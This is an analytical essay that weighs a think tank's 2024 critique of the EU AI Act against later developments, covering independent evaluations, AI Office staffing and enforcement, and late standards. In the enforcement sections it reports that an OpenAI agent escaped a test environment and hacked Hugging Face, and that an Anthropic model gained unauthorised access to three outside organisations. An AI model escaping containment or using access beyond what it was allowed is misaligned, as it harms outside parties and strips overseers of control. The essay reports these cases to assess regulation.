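CFG expected companies to object to the cost. It replied that OpenAI had spent 100 million US dollars to train GPT-4, so companies with such budgets could surely afford "reasonable oversight requirements". The reply is convincing on money alone, because any model above the threshold is expensive to train and smaller developers, such as the CV-screening firm, would pay nothing. However, CFG did not estimate what the evaluations would cost, and the figure does not account for delay, which may worry a company more than the expense when its rivals are about to release something.

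Money also can't quickly produce qualified evaluators, who must understand both model testing and the subject of the risk, such as virology, and be independent of the company. Experts from 19 organisations took part in the AI Office's workshop on qualifications. The Office selected them, so that isn't a count of the whole field, but the Code's second exception would hardly be necessary if evaluators were plentiful. CFG didn't specify whether, under a strict version of its rule, a model would be delayed or exempted when no qualified evaluator is available.

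The objection that outside evaluators threaten secrecy is the hardest for CFG to answer, because CFG itself fears theft. Anyone outside the company with deep access to a model could leak it or have their computer hacked. The Code requires evaluators to have security protocols and protect confidential information, and it lets companies weigh the security risk when they grant deeper access. Evaluators could also work on the company's own machines. These measures reduce the risk but somewhat limit the evaluators' freedom.

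Some of the resistance has faded since the industry letters of 2023. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei wanted was already law in Europe.

### Models used only inside a company

CFG's demand for checks before deployment raises the question of what the Act requires for a model that a company never releases. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on that market.

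In the Commission's reading, internal use still counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained its own large model and used it to decide on loans would be covered. The case is much less certain for a model that a developer uses only to help its researchers build the next one. The developer could call this research, while the Commission might reply that the work is essential to a product the company sells. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

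The Act covers some of this indirectly. If a model is intended for the market, its provider must also address systemic risks from its development, and must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that the model will cross the threshold. But the Act may never apply to a powerful model that never leaves the laboratory, even though someone could still steal it. CFG didn't discuss this case, though doing so would have strengthened its argument for checks before development.

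### CFG's forecasts about new risks

CFG thought the Act's approach would probably be enough for models like GPT-4, which in its view rarely offered more dangerous knowledge than a Google search. It expected that to change soon, writing that models released in 2025 or 2026 could give "meaningful assistance in the creation of man-made pandemics" or cause large-scale accidents because developers understood them poorly. This forecast is hard to disprove because it only says what models "could" do, though it does give dates and name specific dangers.

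On pandemics, the companies' own assessments support this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar step for its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both steps were precautions. They show that the risk had become plausible, not that anyone had used a model this way. In both cases, the companies reported unwelcome findings about their own products, which CFG's criticism of self-reporting made sound less likely than it was.

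There is less evidence on accidents. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. This is the kind of event CFG had in mind, though one such incident is well short of a large-scale accident.

CFG's most extreme estimate looks doubtful. CFG wrote that a planned $100 billion supercomputer, possibly ready by 2028, could train models with up to 100,000 times GPT-4's compute. By CFG's own figures, the supercomputer would cost 1,000 times as much as training GPT-4. Even if its whole price went into a single model, each dollar would have to buy 100 times as much compute as it did for GPT-4.

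CFG also warned that next-generation models might arrive as early as December 2024, before the rules took effect, and repeated a rumour that GPT-5 would appear by the end of that year. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Uuk, in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, is less critical of the lawmakers' timing, arguing that they adapted the Act to general-purpose AI while they were still negotiating it. The Code names biological weapons and loss of control among the risks that every signatory must assess, so the content of the rules wasn't obsolete. But Claude Opus 4 reached the market ten weeks before the rules applied, and the Act gives providers of models released before that date until 2 August 2027 to comply.

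## CFG's assessment of enforcement by the AI Office

In its 2024 article, CFG also warned that the Act could become a "paper tiger" because its rules were unclear and the authorities lacked the capacity to enforce them. CFG thought the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, was better placed than the national authorities, which supervise most high-risk systems. But it had several complaints about the Office.

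### Who supervises what

A national authority supervises the firm's CV-screening tool, and the AI Office supervises the model underneath. If the model's developer sold a similar tool of its own, the AI Office would supervise that too. Part of this division comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026 (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

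| Product | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model | AI Office |
| Tool built on another company's model | National authority, in most cases |
| Tool from the model's developer or a company in the same group | AI Office, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and the courts |
| AI system in a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| AI system used by an EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |

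### The Office's structure and staff

CFG wanted the Office to work like "a start-up within government", but wrote that the Office looked like "a rebranding of existing units in the European Commission". CFG's preferred example was the UK's AI Safety Institute, which had attracted leading technical experts.

The Office is still part of the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, as Politis notes in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that it had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026. About half worked in the two teams most involved in enforcement, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The safety team is probably the evaluation unit that Stan puts at 36 staff. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts,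 which would enlarge the two teams by about half, but the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

These figures only partly address CFG's criticism, since they don't include how many of the staff have worked on frontier models, the most advanced ones. CFG cared more about this experience than about headcount.

The British comparison is also less damaging than CFG suggested. The UK institute tests models but can't fine a company or order a product off the market. The AI Office can do both, and companies can challenge its decisions at the EU's Court of Justice. When the Office pursues a company over an AI system, it must first send its preliminary findings and give the company access to the file. Officials from existing units may know how to build a case that survives in court, while a newly hired machine-learning researcher probably wouldn't. But these officials still need colleagues who can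 judge the quality of a company's safety tests.

### Pay and the lead scientific adviser

According to CFG, private companies paid up to ten times as much as the Office for technical roles. CFG wanted the EU to hire top experts "even if that implies large internal salary discrepancies". This would be hard to do because EU law sets pay grades for Commission staff, so the Office can't simply match an offer from OpenAI. A special scale for AI experts would also invite the same demand from other departments.

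The Omnibus entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure. Its recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the posts the Commission was advertising that summer were contract positions, according to Politis.

CFG's other suggestion, to draw on universities, civil society and companies that specialise in testing AI, has made more progress. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts now supports the Office and held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began. Outside experts can supply knowledge that the Office lacks, but its own staff still have to choose the cases and judge the advice.

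CFG discussed the Office's hiring again in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, an opinion piece by Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel. CFG's copy is undated, but the piece probably dates from autumn 2024, because it describes the Office as more than 100 days into its setup and mentions a proposal that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made "in July". Petropoulos and Reddel urged the Commission not to fill the post of lead scientific adviser internally. They argued that the adviser would influence whom the Office hired and that good scientists would be reluctant to join without a well-qualified leader.

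CFG pointed out that, in under three months, the UK institute had recruited people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies, and that it had Yoshua Bengio on its advisory board. The US institute had hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety. The AI Office had not yet appointed a lead scientific adviser or a head of its AI safety unit.

CFG's argument about leadership is persuasive. Its claim that the EU institutions were "highly unlikely" to have a suitable scientist is weaker, because CFG inferred it from pay and from Europe's shortage of experts. CFG added that if the Commission's internal rules prevented an outside appointment, the Office might have to concentrate on regulation and leave the development of trustworthy AI to a new research institution, the "CERN for AI" that von der Leyen had proposed.

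At the end of July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced the appointment of an outside candidate, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer science professor who works on the safety and verification of AI systems. He fits what Petropoulos and Reddel asked for fairly well, although the biography in the announcement lists only universities and a research institute, not a leading AI company. The timing fits much less well. If the post was empty until then, Abate arrived too late to shape the hiring of the Office's first 145 staff.

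### The first months of enforcement

CFG wanted the AI Office to act much faster than EU institutions usually do and to start with the riskiest models, generally those trained with the most compute. The Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, after a year of "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The European Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice". If they aren't sufficient, the Office can demand information or access to a model, order a company to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of global annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn.

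Shortly before that date, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Like CFG, she wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

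The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. In one case, an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face in July, and in the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

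Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the two cases as the first real test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's account of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office sent these requests because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In November, the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

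The Office took its first formal step within about three weeks, but after four months it had not opened a formal investigation of either company. That is slow compared with the pace of the technology, which was CFG's standard, though it isn't slow for a legal case.

The pace drew criticism in the autumn. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such fast-moving technology. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports his remarks alongside a New York Times article that blamed limited staff and budget. Both complaints resemble ones CFG made two years earlier. The newspaper also described the Act as a cautionary tale, which CFG's title had raised as a possibility.

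But the same article gives a legal reason for delay, which more staff wouldn't resolve. OpenAI's agent escaped from a test environment, and the Act exempts testing before release, so the Office may not have clear authority over the incident, though legal experts disagree about this. CFG's criticism of enforcement assumed that the main problem was a lack of capacity.

The Commission also faces political pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The fine shows that the Commission will still penalise large American companies, but Trump's threat gives it a reason to be careful with OpenAI and Anthropic, however good its technical staff are.

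A second open letter, in November, called for the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories included The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about their compute and test results. This demand is close to CFG's objection to self-reporting, but the letter's remedy is a better-equipped regulator.

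### A foresight unit

CFG also wanted the Office to have a dedicated foresight unit, which would study trends in compute and use them to build several quantitative scenarios of what future models could do. The Office would use these scenarios to decide whom to hire and which new risks to prepare to test for. CFG was disappointed that the Office had been set up without such a unit, against the advice of "several EU heavyweights" whom it didn't name.

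Some of this work now happens in another form. In November 2026 the AI Board, which brings together the member states, discussed recent developments in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*. The Office had presented a similar review to the Act's Advisory Forum two days earlier. These reviews cover past developments, while CFG wanted scenarios of possible future ones. Neither meeting report mentions a foresight unit.

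Such scenarios can be useful even if they don't come true. If the Office had worked through a case in which an agent escapes during testing, it might have found the legal uncertainty before July 2026. But scenarios can easily be wrong, and some of CFG's own forecasts were shaky.

### National authorities and late standards

CFG expected national authorities to struggle more than the Office, especially in small countries, because each would need legal and technical experts to assess a growing number of high-risk systems. Early signs support this. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which body would serve as their single point of contact, though the deadline was 2 August 2025. Missing the deadline doesn't prove that an authority lacks expertise, but a country that hasn't settled who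 is responsible is unlikely to be ready.

CFG's most accurate forecast concerned technical standards, the documents that turn vague duties such as "human oversight" into concrete steps. It reported in 2024 that insiders privately feared the standards would be late and too abstract. Uuk noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures in late 2025 to speed up the work. The Omnibus still moved the date for high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Its recitals cite the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. CFG was right about the timing, but the delay doesn't show whether the standards will be too abstract, or support CFG's much larger claim that Europe was "sleepwalking towards AI irrelevance".

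### Towards a central enforcement agency

CFG suggested that the Office could grow in stages over the long term. It could take on more of the enforcement for high-risk systems, or become the core of an independent agency that enforces several of the EU's digital laws. CFG admitted that this was "far away".

The Omnibus takes a step in the first direction. It doesn't amend the articles on the Office's powers over models, but it makes the Office a much stronger supervisor of the AI systems assigned to it. For those systems, the European Parliament and Council gave it the power to:

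- enter and seal a company's business premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff;
- order access to a system and require the company to preserve data;
- make a company's promises legally binding;
- impose fines, as well as periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply.

The Office can also recover the full cost of its work on a case, including staff costs, from a company that broke the rules. This could ease the budget problem a little, but only after the Office has found a breach. Fines go to the EU's general budget.

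Some of the enforcement procedure is still unfinished. A draft regulation would restart the five-year limit on imposing fines whenever the Office took one of six investigative steps, with a maximum of ten years, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supported the draft but asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

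The EU has taken no comparable step towards an independent agency. CFG wanted one mainly because it would be nimble. Trump's threats suggest a better argument, which CFG didn't make. The Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy, so it has to weigh a fine for an American AI company against the risk of retaliation. An independent agency would be freer to decide on the evidence alone. However, creating one would require new legislation, and moving staff and cases could slow enforcement just as it is starting.
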